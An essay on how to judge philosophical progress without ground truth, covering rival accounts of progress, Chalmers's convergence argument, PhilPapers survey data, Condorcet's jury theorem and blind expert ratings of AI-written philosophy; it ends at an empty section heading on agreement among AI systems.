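# Judging philosophical progress when there is no ground truth

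## What philosophical progress is and whether there has been any

Philosophical progress is improvement over time in what philosophical inquiry achieves, such as better theories or better answers to its questions. Philosophers disagree about what counts as improvement and whether there has been any. This dispute had few practical consequences for most of its history, but it has more now that AI language models write philosophy and somebody has to decide which of their arguments deserve attention.

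Suppose a language model writes a fluent, well-referenced essay on whether moral claims can be objectively true, and a reader finishes it inclined to agree. She still has to judge whether the essay advances the subject or only persuades her. This situation is no longer unusual. Seth Lazar, the executive editor of a new Oxford series on the philosophy of AI, remarks in Weinberg (2026), *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, that AI systems can "one-shot" a superficially plausible philosophy paper, which means producing it from a single request. Daniel Greco, who has met suspected AI papers as an editor and referee, wrote in a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that he had so far found them easy to reject on their content, because they "go on for pages saying very little". But he was uncomfortable with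 rejecting a paper that makes a worthwhile contribution merely because an AI system wrote it. Judging papers by their contribution is a reasonable policy, but it depends entirely on being able to recognise a worthwhile one.

An examiner can mark a sum against the answer key, and a meteorologist can check a forecast against the next day's weather. Each has ground truth, an independently known right answer. The reader of the essay on morality is judging an answer to a conceptual question, which has no accessible ground truth and no agreed method for settling it, though people can still weigh arguments about it. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI safety, draws a similar line within alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he is most hopeful about automating the research that experiments and formal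 methods can check. For conceptual research, the main check is that "humans think about it", which Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls a comparatively underpowered way to evaluate anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It describes "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, so automated research could contain errors nobody notices and still produce a compelling case. Human judgement on a conceptual question, as defined here, may be biased in this way or only weak.

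When people cannot measure a quality directly, they usually measure a proxy for it, such as expert approval of a paper. Proxies can come from output evaluation, which means reading the work and judging it, or from process evaluation, which means judging the system or method that produced it. For instance, process evaluation might study how an AI system behaves on tasks where readers can reliably judge the output, and infer how it will behave where they cannot. Carlsmith wants both kinds of evaluation, partly because he doubts how widely output evaluation can be used. It seems hard to him, for example, to equip average online pieceworkers to evaluate new research in string theory.

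### Four accounts of progress

A proxy for philosophical progress is useful only if it tracks progress, so we first need to say what progress is. Ilkka Niiniluoto, a philosopher of science, separates three questions that people tend to confuse: what progress is, whether it has happened, and how anyone could recognise it. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton apply this distinction to philosophy and point out that answering the second or third question requires some answer to the first. Agreement among philosophers, for example, might be evidence of progress without being part of what progress is. Dellsén and his co-authors also distinguish what constitutes progress from what only promotes it. New mathematics may make a better theory possible, but on most accounts the theory, not the mathematics, constitutes the progress. They discuss cognitive progress, so they do not count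 improvements in a discipline's funding or fairness.

Four accounts of cognitive progress dominate the debate about science, and each has a philosophical counterpart.

The truthlikeness account, which goes back to Karl Popper, says that we make progress when we accept theories that are closer to the whole truth than their predecessors were. One false theory can therefore improve on another, as Niels Bohr's model of the atom improved on the picture of electrons embedded like plums in a pudding. In Niiniluoto's version, C\* is the maximally specific claim in a language L that captures everything true. Any theory T leaves certain possibilities open, so we can write its content as a disjunction of maximally specific claims, C₁ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ. The truthlikeness of T depends on how similar those disjuncts are to C\*. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, but it is more truthlike than the true claim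 "the Earth is not flat" because it is much more informative. In ethics, C\* would have to include the normative facts, if there are any, and a precise but mistaken theory of when lying is wrong might then be more truthlike than the safe claim that lying is sometimes wrong.

On the problem-solving account proposed by Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, progress is a reduction in the number and importance of unsolved problems within a research tradition, which is roughly a community with shared assumptions about what needs explaining. The tradition decides what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution, so it can make progress either by solving a problem or by ceasing to regard it as one. For example, physicists before Newton worried about how gravity could act at a distance. Newton's followers stopped regarding this as a problem, and Einstein later solved it with the curvature of space-time.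 The account is hard to apply to philosophy because it is unclear which group is the tradition. Analytic philosophy as a whole disagrees too much about method to qualify. If each philosopher sets her own standards instead, a lenient philosopher and a strict one can give very different reports of how much progress there has been and both be right.

Alexander Bird's epistemic account equates progress with the accumulation of knowledge. A theory contributes only if it is true and people believe it with justification, so a lucky guess doesn't count. In philosophy, justification is the hard part because an opponent who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to reject.

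Finnur Dellsén developed the last account, called noetic from the Greek for understanding. On this account, we make progress on a phenomenon when we become better able to explain or predict it correctly. Justification is not required, and idealisations are allowed where they help. For example, formal epistemologists model people as having infinitely fine-grained degrees of confidence. Nobody has these, but the model still explains how confidence in "A and B" ought to depend on confidence in A and in B.

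### One example under all four

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a very short paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realising it. His belief is true and justified, but hardly anybody would call it knowledge. Most epistemologists regard the paper as a model of philosophical success, though whether it was progress depends on which account of philosophical progress one accepts.

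On the truthlikeness account, the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief was an achievement even though it was false. It is much closer to the truth than the unreflective idea that knowledge is just true belief, and later proposals, such as justified true belief whose truth is not due to luck, are plausibly closer still. Dellsén and colleagues read the episode this way. It is less obvious whether Gettier's own paper counts as progress on this account. If philosophers had simply replaced the definition with its denial, they would have exchanged an informative falsehood for an uninformative truth, as if geographers had replaced "the Earth is a sphere" with "the Earth is not flat". The gain depends on philosophers having kept truth, belief and justification as necessary conditions and looked for a further one, as most did.

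Measuring philosophical progress by the number of open problems gives odd results. "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" (Gettier 1963) created an open problem for philosophers who had regarded the definition of knowledge as settled, and every proposed repair brought counterexamples of its own. By this measure, they regressed. One could reply that they had also settled whether justified true belief suffices for knowledge, but then the verdict depends on how one lists the questions. Some epistemologists later concluded that knowledge has no analysis and stopped looking for one, which would also reduce the number of open problems.

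On the epistemic account, the paper is a clear but small gain. Nobody could have known that the old definition was true, because it is false. Philosophers now know that it is false, and they agree on this to a degree that is rare in their subject. But the competing repairs all have able defenders, so at least if disagreement among competent people undermines knowledge, philosophers do not know the right definition.

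*What Is Philosophical Progress?*, a later paper by Dellsén, Firing and colleagues, applies the understanding account to the same case. It treats the old definition as a model on which knowledge depends on truth, belief, justification and nothing else. Gettier's cases refute the "nothing else". Anyone who reads them can represent what knowledge depends on more accurately than before, even without a replacement theory, so Gettier's paper was progress from the day it appeared. Whether the episode counts as a gain, a loss or a matter of bookkeeping therefore depends on the account of progress, since no fact about 1963 is in dispute.

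### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers set the terms of the recent debate with *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He separates an Existence Question (is there progress in philosophy?), a Comparison Question (is there as much as in science?) and an Explanation Question (why isn't there more?). To the first he answers that there obviously is. His argument concerns the second:

1. There has not been large collective convergence on the big questions of philosophy.
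2. If there has been no large collective convergence on those questions, there has been none to the truth about them.
3. So there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy.

The big questions of a time are the ones that people in the field would have listed at that time, such as how mind relates to body or whether there is free will. Convergence is the growth in agreement, over a period, on whichever answer is dominant at the end. Chalmers measures it on the questions that were big at the start of the period, because a question that everyone now agrees on would be unlikely to appear on today's list. He suggests measuring agreement with a variant of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between pairs of respondents and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Convergence is "large" if it is as large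 as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

The second premise is not a truism because it compares philosophy with science. It would be false if scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers moved slowly towards the truth. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, especially if we frame each question as a choice between a few broad options, since a theory that is wrong in its details can still fall under the right option.

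The first premise is empirical, and Chalmers admits that there is little data on it. A 2009 survey of professional philosophers found few views held by large majorities, but measuring convergence would require similar surveys from 1909 and 1809, and matching ones for the sciences. Without those, he compares the problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's introductory book of 1912. By Chalmers's count, about ten of Hilbert's 23 problems had clear solutions and seven more had partial ones. None of Russell's problems had led to universal agreement, and almost none to anything close. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because Hilbert picked problems for working mathematicians to solve, while Russell picked the ones that make people take up philosophy.

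Critics can point out that physics, psychology and other sciences grew out of philosophy, and that the questions they answered are no longer counted as philosophical. Chalmers replies that anyone who uses this to explain why the remaining questions are still open has conceded his thesis, and that only a small share of the big questions left philosophy after 1809. He also grants that some questions are no longer counted as big ones because philosophers came to agree on them, perhaps including whether all people are equal. His thesis requires only that this happens less often than in the sciences.

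The thesis is modest because of its qualifications. Without "large", it would be false, since philosophers have moved some way towards atheism and physicalism, though this may or may not be movement towards the truth. Without "collective", it might be false too, because individuals or schools may have found the right answers and failed to convince the rest. Without "big", it is false, because philosophers agree that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, and they often agree on other negative and conditional claims. Nobody doubts that they also understand the issues better than they used to. Chalmers counts all of these as progress, but he thinks that truth has a certain primacy among the aims of philosophy, and that without agreement a community cannot collectively know an answer even if some of its members do.

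Chalmers begins his explanation of the shortfall with how philosophical arguments work. Scientists and mathematicians can often reach surprising conclusions from premises that their colleagues would find very hard to reject, but philosophers almost never can. A philosopher faced with a good argument against her view works out which premise she has to deny, denies it, and finds the consequences acceptable. Arguments therefore lead philosophers to replace bad versions of their theories with more sophisticated ones, while the disagreement continues. Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations, including merely verbal disputes, professional incentives and the absence of any evolutionary pressure to be good at philosophy. He thinks each may be partly right, but that even together they don't identify what is distinctive about philosophical questions. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen suspect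 that humans are simply not clever enough, and Chalmers notes that more intelligent artificial beings might then find the answers. He does not discuss the further problem that people too limited to answer a question may also be too limited to recognise the answer.

### Dietrich, Stoljar and Cappelen

Eric Dietrich denies that philosophy has made even partial progress. Grundmann, in *Progress and Historical Reflection in Philosophy*, quotes his verdict that it "has not progressed one iota". Dietrich's evidence is that old positions survive. Plenty of philosophers still defend versions of Aristotle's philosophy, while no serious physicist defends his physics. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. As Grundmann observes of similar arguments, physicists keep acquiring new instruments and data, whereas philosophers rely largely on intuitions and a priori reflection, which change little over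 the centuries. Old views would therefore keep their defenders for a long time even if philosophers were slowly getting things right. Dietrich would also have to deny that the result of Gettier's paper was any philosophical advance, which is hard to believe on any account of progress except the one that measures it by counting open problems.

Daniel Stoljar replies that the pessimists mistake new problems for old ones. On his view, philosophers solved René Descartes's mind-body problem and largely agree on the solution, and philosophers of mind now argue about a successor problem with the same name. Since Chalmers himself proposes to measure convergence on past questions, he and Stoljar disagree about how finely to divide questions, which neither the surveys nor Hilbert's list can settle. If questions are divided finely enough, almost any dispute can be described as a series of solved problems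 followed by one open problem.

Stoljar supports the claim with an analysis of what he calls boundary problems. A boundary problem is a set of claims that cannot all be true, and his example comes from W. V. Quine's work on meaning:

- There are facts about meaning.
- If there are facts about meaning, facts about behaviour necessitate all of them.
- If there are facts about meaning, facts about behaviour do not necessitate all of them.

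Philosophers have largely rejected the second claim, and Stoljar counts the problem as solved. Critics object that rejecting the claim doesn't explain what does determine the facts about meaning. Dellsén and colleagues sensibly treat the rejection as progress, but add that degrees of progress matter too, and that a true theory of what meaning depends on would have been greater progress. Dellsén, Firing and colleagues make a more damaging criticism. Stoljar lists sufficient conditions for progress and leaves room for others, so we can use his view to show that a piece of work was progress but never that it wasn't, and the reader with the AI-written essay needs to be able to do both.

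Herman Cappelen is more optimistic still, and holds that in one sense philosophy has answered all its big questions. He compares the search for philosophical truth to a group's hunt for a gold coin in a haystack. If one member finds the coin, the group has found it, and likewise, if one philosopher knows the answer, philosophers collectively know it. But the analogy relies on everyone being able to see that the finder has the coin. When equally able philosophers disagree about free will, an onlooker cannot tell which of them knows the truth, even if one does. Dellsén and colleagues raise a different objection, that one person's progress does not amount to progress for the discipline when others may be regressing at the same time.

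### Progress without agreement

Cappelen is not alone in denying that progress needs convergence, and the four accounts of progress leave much room for this view. Widespread disagreement threatens progress most directly if progress requires justification, because disagreement from able colleagues is a reason to doubt one's own belief. Only the epistemic account requires justification, and even there the threat depends on the theory of justification. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, the dissenters may just have used a less reliable process. On the other accounts, a community can move closer to the truth or understand more while its members disagree, though this leaves open whether the community has progressed when only some of its members have.

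In *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, Keren disputes the pessimists' premise about what philosophy is for. Nobody thinks agreement is valuable in itself, so the argument from disagreement must assume that philosophy's primary goal is true answers, or knowledge of them. Keren holds that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is understanding philosophical problems. A person may learn from a reliable informant that moral realism is true and still have little idea what makes it true, so on this view most of the philosophical work would remain. Chalmers agrees that understanding has grown a great deal, but he calls settling for that a lowering of sights. Much of the dispute is over how to rank goals that both sides accept.

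Dellsén, Firing and colleagues give another account based on understanding, in which the discipline progresses when its research puts people in a position to understand more, whether or not anybody does. They argue from an example of Bird's in which Dr N. publishes a discovery, everyone who read it dies or forgets it, and years later Professor O. finds it through an index and builds on it. It would be odd to think that the field had regressed in the meantime. The example is persuasive for one forgotten paper in a searchable archive, but less so for one good essay among a hundred thousand fluent bad ones, which is equally public and much harder to find. They acknowledge that ease of access matters and leave it for later work.

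Some accounts define philosophical progress without requiring truth. Helen Beebee proposes that philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of views are coherent and withstand examination, with no further question of which set is right. Dellsén, Firing and colleagues reply that philosophy could then progress while its theories became steadily less accurate. They also warn against defining progress so that it is easy to find, because a pessimist can concede the word "progress" and still ask why philosophers have so few of the positive, true results that scientists have. Grundmann illustrates the problem with leaving out truth by observing that astrologers, too, could add new questions and finer distinctions to their subject and solve some of the problems they set themselves.

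In 2026 the use of AI in research turned these positions into a public argument. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on Brian Leiter's philosophy blog, Dan Kaufman objected to colleagues who think the point of research is to accumulate "important truths", so that it does not matter how one arrives at them. He argued that philosophy will not accumulate such truths, since philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant subject for millennia. He also argued that philosophy is closer to literature than to science, so it matters whose ideas they are and in what voice they appear. He later added that he does not deny progress, only the kind that many of his colleagues have in mind.

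The comments under the post contain better arguments than the slogans on either side. David Wallace called the millennia of disagreement a selection effect, because questions such as whether matter consists of atoms moved to other departments once people could answer them. He also asked why a book like Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room*, on free will, is valuable. If the value lies in the process by which Dennett wrote it, AI systems cannot do philosophy. If it lies in what the book does for readers, whether AI can write one as good is an empirical question, and he thought it could not yet. Another commenter defended a more modest view of progress as the accumulation of small truths such as "view X has the unexpected consequence P". A complete set would show which combinations of views are consistent, but not which to believe. This seems the most defensible version of the idea, and it fits Chalmers's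 remark that philosophers do agree on conditional claims. But small truths are of little use to philosophers who insist on checking each one before building on it. Lewis Ross, whose paper LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) summarises, asks what purpose thousands of narrow publications serve when philosophers are so reluctant to defer to one another's work.

Lazar's position is milder than Kaufman's. His series "sees philosophical progress as being about more than just the accumulation of true claims", so truth is still one of the aims, and he presents its annual conference as part of how the series is meant to contribute. Kaufman's view has a harsher consequence for the reader with the essay. If part of a work's value lies in the person it came from, she could not judge what it is worth from the text alone, however closely she read it.

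### What each account requires of a test

If progress is closeness to the truth, a test of progress must measure both accuracy and informativeness. A referee who looks only for errors will favour the essay that claims least, and will rank "lying is sometimes wrong" above moral theories that say far more but contain some errors. The test must also compare each theory with the one before, since a false theory counts as progress if it is closer to the truth than its predecessor.

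The problem-solving account of progress requires someone to list the problems and rate their importance before reading an essay. Otherwise, an essay can count as progress by persuading readers not to care about a hard problem. Even with a list set in advance, the judgment that an essay made progress holds only for people who accept that list and its ratings.

The epistemic account is more demanding because it counts justification as part of progress. If people are justified only by reasons they can grasp, readers must be able to follow and assess the argument, so output evaluation is indispensable. If a reliable source is enough, a true answer from a reliable system could count as knowledge even if no reader could reconstruct the reasoning, and the test would have to establish that the system is reliable. Either way, enough of the community must come to hold the belief.

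If philosophical progress means better understanding, we should judge it by what people can do after reading. Someone who has learnt from Gettier can judge new cases that the old definition of knowledge gets wrong, and explain her judgement. Her sense of having understood is poor evidence, since a merely persuasive essay would give her the same feeling. Her explanations and predictions also have to be correct, and conceptual questions have no established answers to check them against.

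## Agreement among expert philosophers

On most accounts, philosophers can make progress without agreeing, but their agreement could still be evidence of progress. If three friends add up a restaurant bill separately and reach the same total, it is probably right, because there are many ways to add wrongly and all three are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The inference is weaker if they are careless, and worthless if two of them copied from the third. A reader who cannot check the answer to a philosophical question might likewise ask what most philosophers think, provided that philosophers are good enough at answering it and do not copy one another.

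### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet made this reasoning exact in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of judges vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each judge has the same probability p of being right. The judges also meet the independence condition: whatever the right answer is, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

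P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. With 101 judges the majority is right when at least 51 of them are. If each is right 60% of the time, this happens about 98% of the time, so a large group can be very reliable even though its members are not. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse.

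Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, asks whether philosophers meet the theorem's two conditions. Later versions of the theorem make them easier to meet. Judges can differ in ability as long as their average chance of being right is above one half, and there are versions for questions with more than two answers. Judges can also talk to each other and still be independent. If 99 people believe something only because the hundredth does, their agreement counts as only one opinion. But David Estlund showed that a group can have opinion leaders whom some members follow some of the time, with an effect like shrinking the group.

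Philosophers read and argue with each other, but Smith thinks this is mostly harmless because they make up their own minds about the arguments, and a philosopher who simply repeats a famous colleague's view will struggle to publish it. This seems too generous, because philosophers also share teachers and reading lists. Smith cites G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his contemporaries at Oxford believed in the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, while most of those educated at Harvard did not. Even if none of them deferred to anyone, the votes within each university would be far from independent.

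### The PhilPapers surveys

The best evidence on how far philosophers agree comes from two surveys. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports the first, in which 931 philosophers from 99 departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, answered 30 questions in November 2009. For the second, in late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, including people elsewhere in the world who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 additional ones. The table shows, for some of the 2020 questions, the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each of the two most popular listed answers.

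| Question | Most popular answer | Next |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible, 81.7% | Impermissible, 13.1% |
| External world | It exists and we can know about it, 79.5% | Idealism, 6.6% |
| Would you enter a machine that gives you ideal experiences? | No, 76.9% | Yes, 13.3% |
| God | Atheism, 66.9% | Theism, 18.9% |
| Mind | Physicalism, 51.9% | Non-physicalism, 32.1% |
| Aesthetic value | Objective, 43.5% | Subjective, 40.6% |
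| Time travel | Possible, 42.3% | Impossible, 41.0% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1% |

The strongest agreement was that some adult humans are conscious, which 95% accepted. Philosophers also agree that the external world exists. Nearly everybody who has never studied philosophy believes both things too, so this agreement is little evidence of what philosophical inquiry can achieve. Philosophers are often split almost evenly on the classic theoretical disputes. In normative ethics, for example, consequentialism, at 30.6%, was close behind its two rivals.

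Philosophers seem to agree less about Gettier's cases, the standard example of philosophical agreement, than textbooks suggest. When Bourget and Chalmers asked for the right analysis of knowledge, 24% of respondents accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, the definition that these cases are supposed to have refuted. Some may have meant justified true belief with a further condition added, though they could have chosen "other analysis" instead. Epistemologists were somewhat less likely than other respondents to choose justified true belief.

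The sample was not representative. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond, and about 80% of respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. Correcting for specialism and gender changed few results by more than three percentage points. This correction cannot account for the choice of questions, which came almost entirely from the analytic tradition.

To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 results with those of 648 respondents from similar departments in 2020. They took the share of people who endorsed a view and no rival, subtracted the average share across the available answers, and called the change in this number a swing. The largest swing, of 7.5 points, was away from invariantism, the view that the standards for knowing something do not vary with the conversation. Contextualism, the view that they do, gained 5.1 points. Non-classical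 logic gained 6.7 points, mainly because support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%. Support for non-classical logic itself rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%, and most of the support that classical logic lost went to "other" answers. The 2020 survey also made it easier to endorse several answers, which counts as "other" here.

Philosophers did not generally move towards agreement. Some shifts strengthened a majority view, such as compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Others strengthened a minority view, and on aesthetic value the leading view changed from objective to subjective. But eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and Chalmers's argument about convergence concerns centuries.

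### Specialists

Even if agreement among philosophers is evidence, agreement among those who have studied a question for decades may not be better evidence. In the philosophy of religion, leaving aside "other" answers, 78% of specialists endorsed theism, against 17% of other philosophers. The two groups have majorities of about four to one on opposite sides, so the specialists agree with each other no more than other philosophers do.

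Specialists in the philosophy of religion may be more likely to believe in God because they know the arguments and the arguments are good. Another explanation is that people who already believe in God are more likely to devote a career to the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data cannot settle which way the influence runs, but correlations with other views offer some evidence for the second explanation. The specialists were much less likely than others to think abortion permissible, and the correlation (−0.42) was about as strong as the one with theism (0.40). They were also more likely to accept capital punishment. Studying the cosmological argument would not obviously change anyone's mind about abortion, whereas a religious upbringing might explain both the view and the choice of career. This evidence is not decisive, because a philosopher whom the arguments converted might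 change her moral views too. Knowing what people believed before they specialised would help more.

Specialists in other areas differed less from other philosophers. Decision theorists favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to turn down money because a reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do. Aestheticians were more inclined to think that aesthetic value is objective. Selection may explain the aestheticians' view too, since someone who thinks beauty is a matter of taste has less reason to spend years studying it. But few people arrive at university with a view about Newcomb's problem, so decision theorists seem more likely to have got theirs from their training or teachers.

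### Are philosophers better than chance?

Nobody can measure how often philosophers are right about the mind without first knowing the truth about it, and the size of the majority doesn't help. Of the roughly 1,450 respondents who chose a side, 62% chose physicalism. If they were equally reliable and independent, so large a group would divide almost exactly in line with its members' reliability. We would therefore expect this result if physicalism is true and philosophers are right 62% of the time, but also if it is false and they are right 38% of the time. The majority supports physicalism only if there is some other reason to think philosophers do better than chance.

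An indirect test of philosophers' expertise is whether irrelevant factors change their answers. In studies published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Those with expertise on the issue were no less affected than other philosophers.

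The 2020 survey repeated the test on a larger scale with the trolley and footbridge cases. In the first, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the second, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Among philosophers who refused to push, 84% would divert the trolley if they had seen the trolley case first, but only 67% if they had seen the footbridge case first. Across all respondents, the gap was about 12 points. Nearly all philosophers who were willing to push would also divert the trolley, whichever case they saw first. Apparently some people who have just refused to kill one to save five feel they should refuse again. Wanting to be consistent may be reasonable, but it should also affect people who see the cases in the other order.

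This is worrying, but it does not show that philosophers do worse than chance. A majority favoured diverting the trolley whichever order the cases came in. Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant order effects after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the trolley cases may be unusual. But if most teachers present the trolley cases in the same order, that order would push a generation of students in the same direction, producing correlated errors as well as individual ones.

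Smith's broader argument against better-than-chance reliability rests on myside bias, the tendency to gather and assess evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later research found that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias, and some of it suggests that they are better at defending what they already think. If philosophers are like everyone else, a philosopher with a strong opinion will probably be right at the end of her inquiry only if she was right at the start. The group's reliability then depends on how many of its members started out right, which nobody knows.

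The bias should matter less for questions on which people have no prior convictions. Few people have feelings about the rules of modal logic before they study it, but many do about God or the proper role of government. Smith considers whether agreement might be informative on abstract or narrow questions, but finds the distinction hard to apply. Graduate students become attached to abstract theories too, and people can use their convictions about large questions as premises in arguments about small ones. Agreement may be a sign of truth on some questions, but we can't tell which ones, so Smith concludes that we should not treat it as a sign of truth on any given question.

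Smith argues that scientific consensus is worth trusting even if scientists are just as biased as philosophers, because scientists agree more about what counts as evidence and experiments can eventually overturn a favourite theory, as they did the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Philosophers disagree even about whether intuitions are evidence, so each has more room to select the evidence she likes.

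I think Smith's pessimism is largely right, but the better-than-chance condition is not quite the right test. Agreement is evidence for an answer only if philosophers would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false. Smith grants that philosophers probably meet the better-than-chance condition on the external world, since nearly all of them start out believing in it and the belief is presumably true. But they would have started out with the same belief if a demon had been deceiving them, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

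Philosophers' changes of mind could be useful evidence. Frank Jackson, for example, became famous for an argument against physicalism and later rejected it. Smith mentions such conversions as an objection and answers that a tendency allows exceptions. But myside bias cannot explain why someone gives up a view she has publicly defended. If philosophers who abandoned strong convictions mostly moved in one direction, that would be better evidence than a large majority of people who had never moved. The surveys contain little evidence of this kind. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, most net swings were below two points, and the largest, 5.9 points, was towards not diverting the trolley. Many individual changes could have cancelled out, but in that case they did not favour either side.

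### Blind judgements of AI-written philosophy

Experts could also agree on the quality of a piece of work, which is closer to what the reader of an AI-written essay needs. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 people in philosophy from 2023 to 2025. At the start, nine were students and four were professors. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question, and a language model answered them all. The participants then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, on a five-point scale they had designed.

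| Year | Model | Mean rating, AI | Mean rating, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI answers scored higher on all six criteria, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews with the same participants, one professor dismissed ChatGPT in 2023 as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most participants accepted it as a useful assistant, but by 2025, despite the higher scores, they were arguing that it could not do philosophy even in principle, because it has no life from which philosophical problems could arise. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) quotes a later version of the study, according to which participants "sharpened the boundaries they drew around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking".

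Weinberg suggests that this could be defensive goalpost-moving or, as the researchers prefer, a renewed attention to what makes philosophy human, and perhaps some of each. The two sets of judgements need not conflict, since someone can rate a text highly and deny that its producer understands it, just as she can admire a proof and deny that the computer that found it knows any mathematics. But some participants had also said that AI work merely spliced ideas together and lacked originality. That is a claim about the texts, and the group's blind ratings count against it. Anyone using expert opinion as a test should therefore collect it before telling the experts where the work came from.

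The ratings are weaker evidence that AI philosophy was better than human philosophy. Only eleven people answered each year, and they received 40 yuan annually for taking part and may not have tried very hard. Short answers to set questions are also very different from original research. The averages do not show how much the expert raters agreed with each other.

### Should a good philosophical community agree?

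Agreement may not indicate truth, but Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, suggests, more radically, that widespread agreement could be a sign of something wrong. She imagines two large communities of philosophers that last for as long as we like. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the central questions. They might all accept that morality is about maximising pleasure and write books about which version of the view is best. In the other, people defend almost every possible position, some deny that they exist, and each generation overturns what the last one settled. Helton finds it obvious that the convergent community falls short of the philosophical ideal, while the divergent one might not.

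Helton doubts that the convergent community seems defective only because it is unfamiliar, since people longed to fly before there were aircraft. A more natural explanation is that we suspect its members are dogmatic or that somebody is suppressing dissent. I find the intuition that it is defective weaker if we add that students arrive with every possible view and come to agree after years of free argument. But Helton's second argument for her conclusion doesn't need the intuition. She argues that it is extremely hard to imagine how a flourishing community of any size could reach lasting agreement by anything like our present methods.

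She concludes that either convergence is a symptom of a defect, at least in some areas of philosophy, or our methods are so crude that no amount of careful work with them could produce philosophical knowledge. Defenders of convergence can accept the second option, which is not absurd, since chemistry once had crude methods too. But then they cannot use agreement as a test now. If philosophers agreed about free will tomorrow, they would have done so by methods that, on this option, cannot yield knowledge of the answer.

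Smith does not think agreement is a defect, and holds that it would be a great good if philosophers agreed on the truth but worth nothing if they agreed on a falsehood. This seems to me the better position. There is a good case for keeping many views alive while a question is open, because a community that backs a single answer has no protection if that answer is wrong. But this does not mean the community should stay divided once it has good reason to settle.

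### Taking a philosopher's word for it

Even a reliable consensus would be of little use if nobody relied on it, and philosophers are reluctant to defer to each other on philosophical questions. Many think you should work out for yourself whether God exists or what makes an action right, even if you would ask an expert for the atomic number of gold. Lewis Ross of LSE argued in a 2026 paper for the Aristotelian Society that this reluctance goes too far.

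Ross grants that a philosopher should not settle a big question by asking a colleague. The choice of colleague would be arbitrary, since another would probably give a different answer. But this objection applies in any field where experts disagree, so it does not show that philosophical questions are special. On smaller questions, Ross thinks deference is sensible when you know you share the other person's basic assumptions and methods. For instance, a welfarist studying how to measure welfare can accept another welfarist's result without first refuting the view that lying is always wrong. Such shared assumptions hold a research programme together, and logicians and social choice theorists, who agree on what counts as a proof, already have them.

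A result accepted in this way is conditional. A welfarist learns from it how to measure welfare if welfare is what matters, but someone who doubts that assumption learns much less. Ross admits that any individual is rather unlikely to have joined the right camp.

Deference also makes agreement weaker evidence. If fifty philosophers accept a result because they trust the one who checked it, they save time, but their fifty-one opinions give an outsider only one independent judgment. Alison Hills distinguishes this kind of acceptance from cases in which people see the force of an argument for themselves, as most readers of Gettier do. Agreement of the second kind takes each person more work but gives an outsider stronger evidence. An outsider would therefore need to know how many of the philosophers who accept a result have checked it, and neither PhilPapers survey collected this information.

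## Agreement among AI systems

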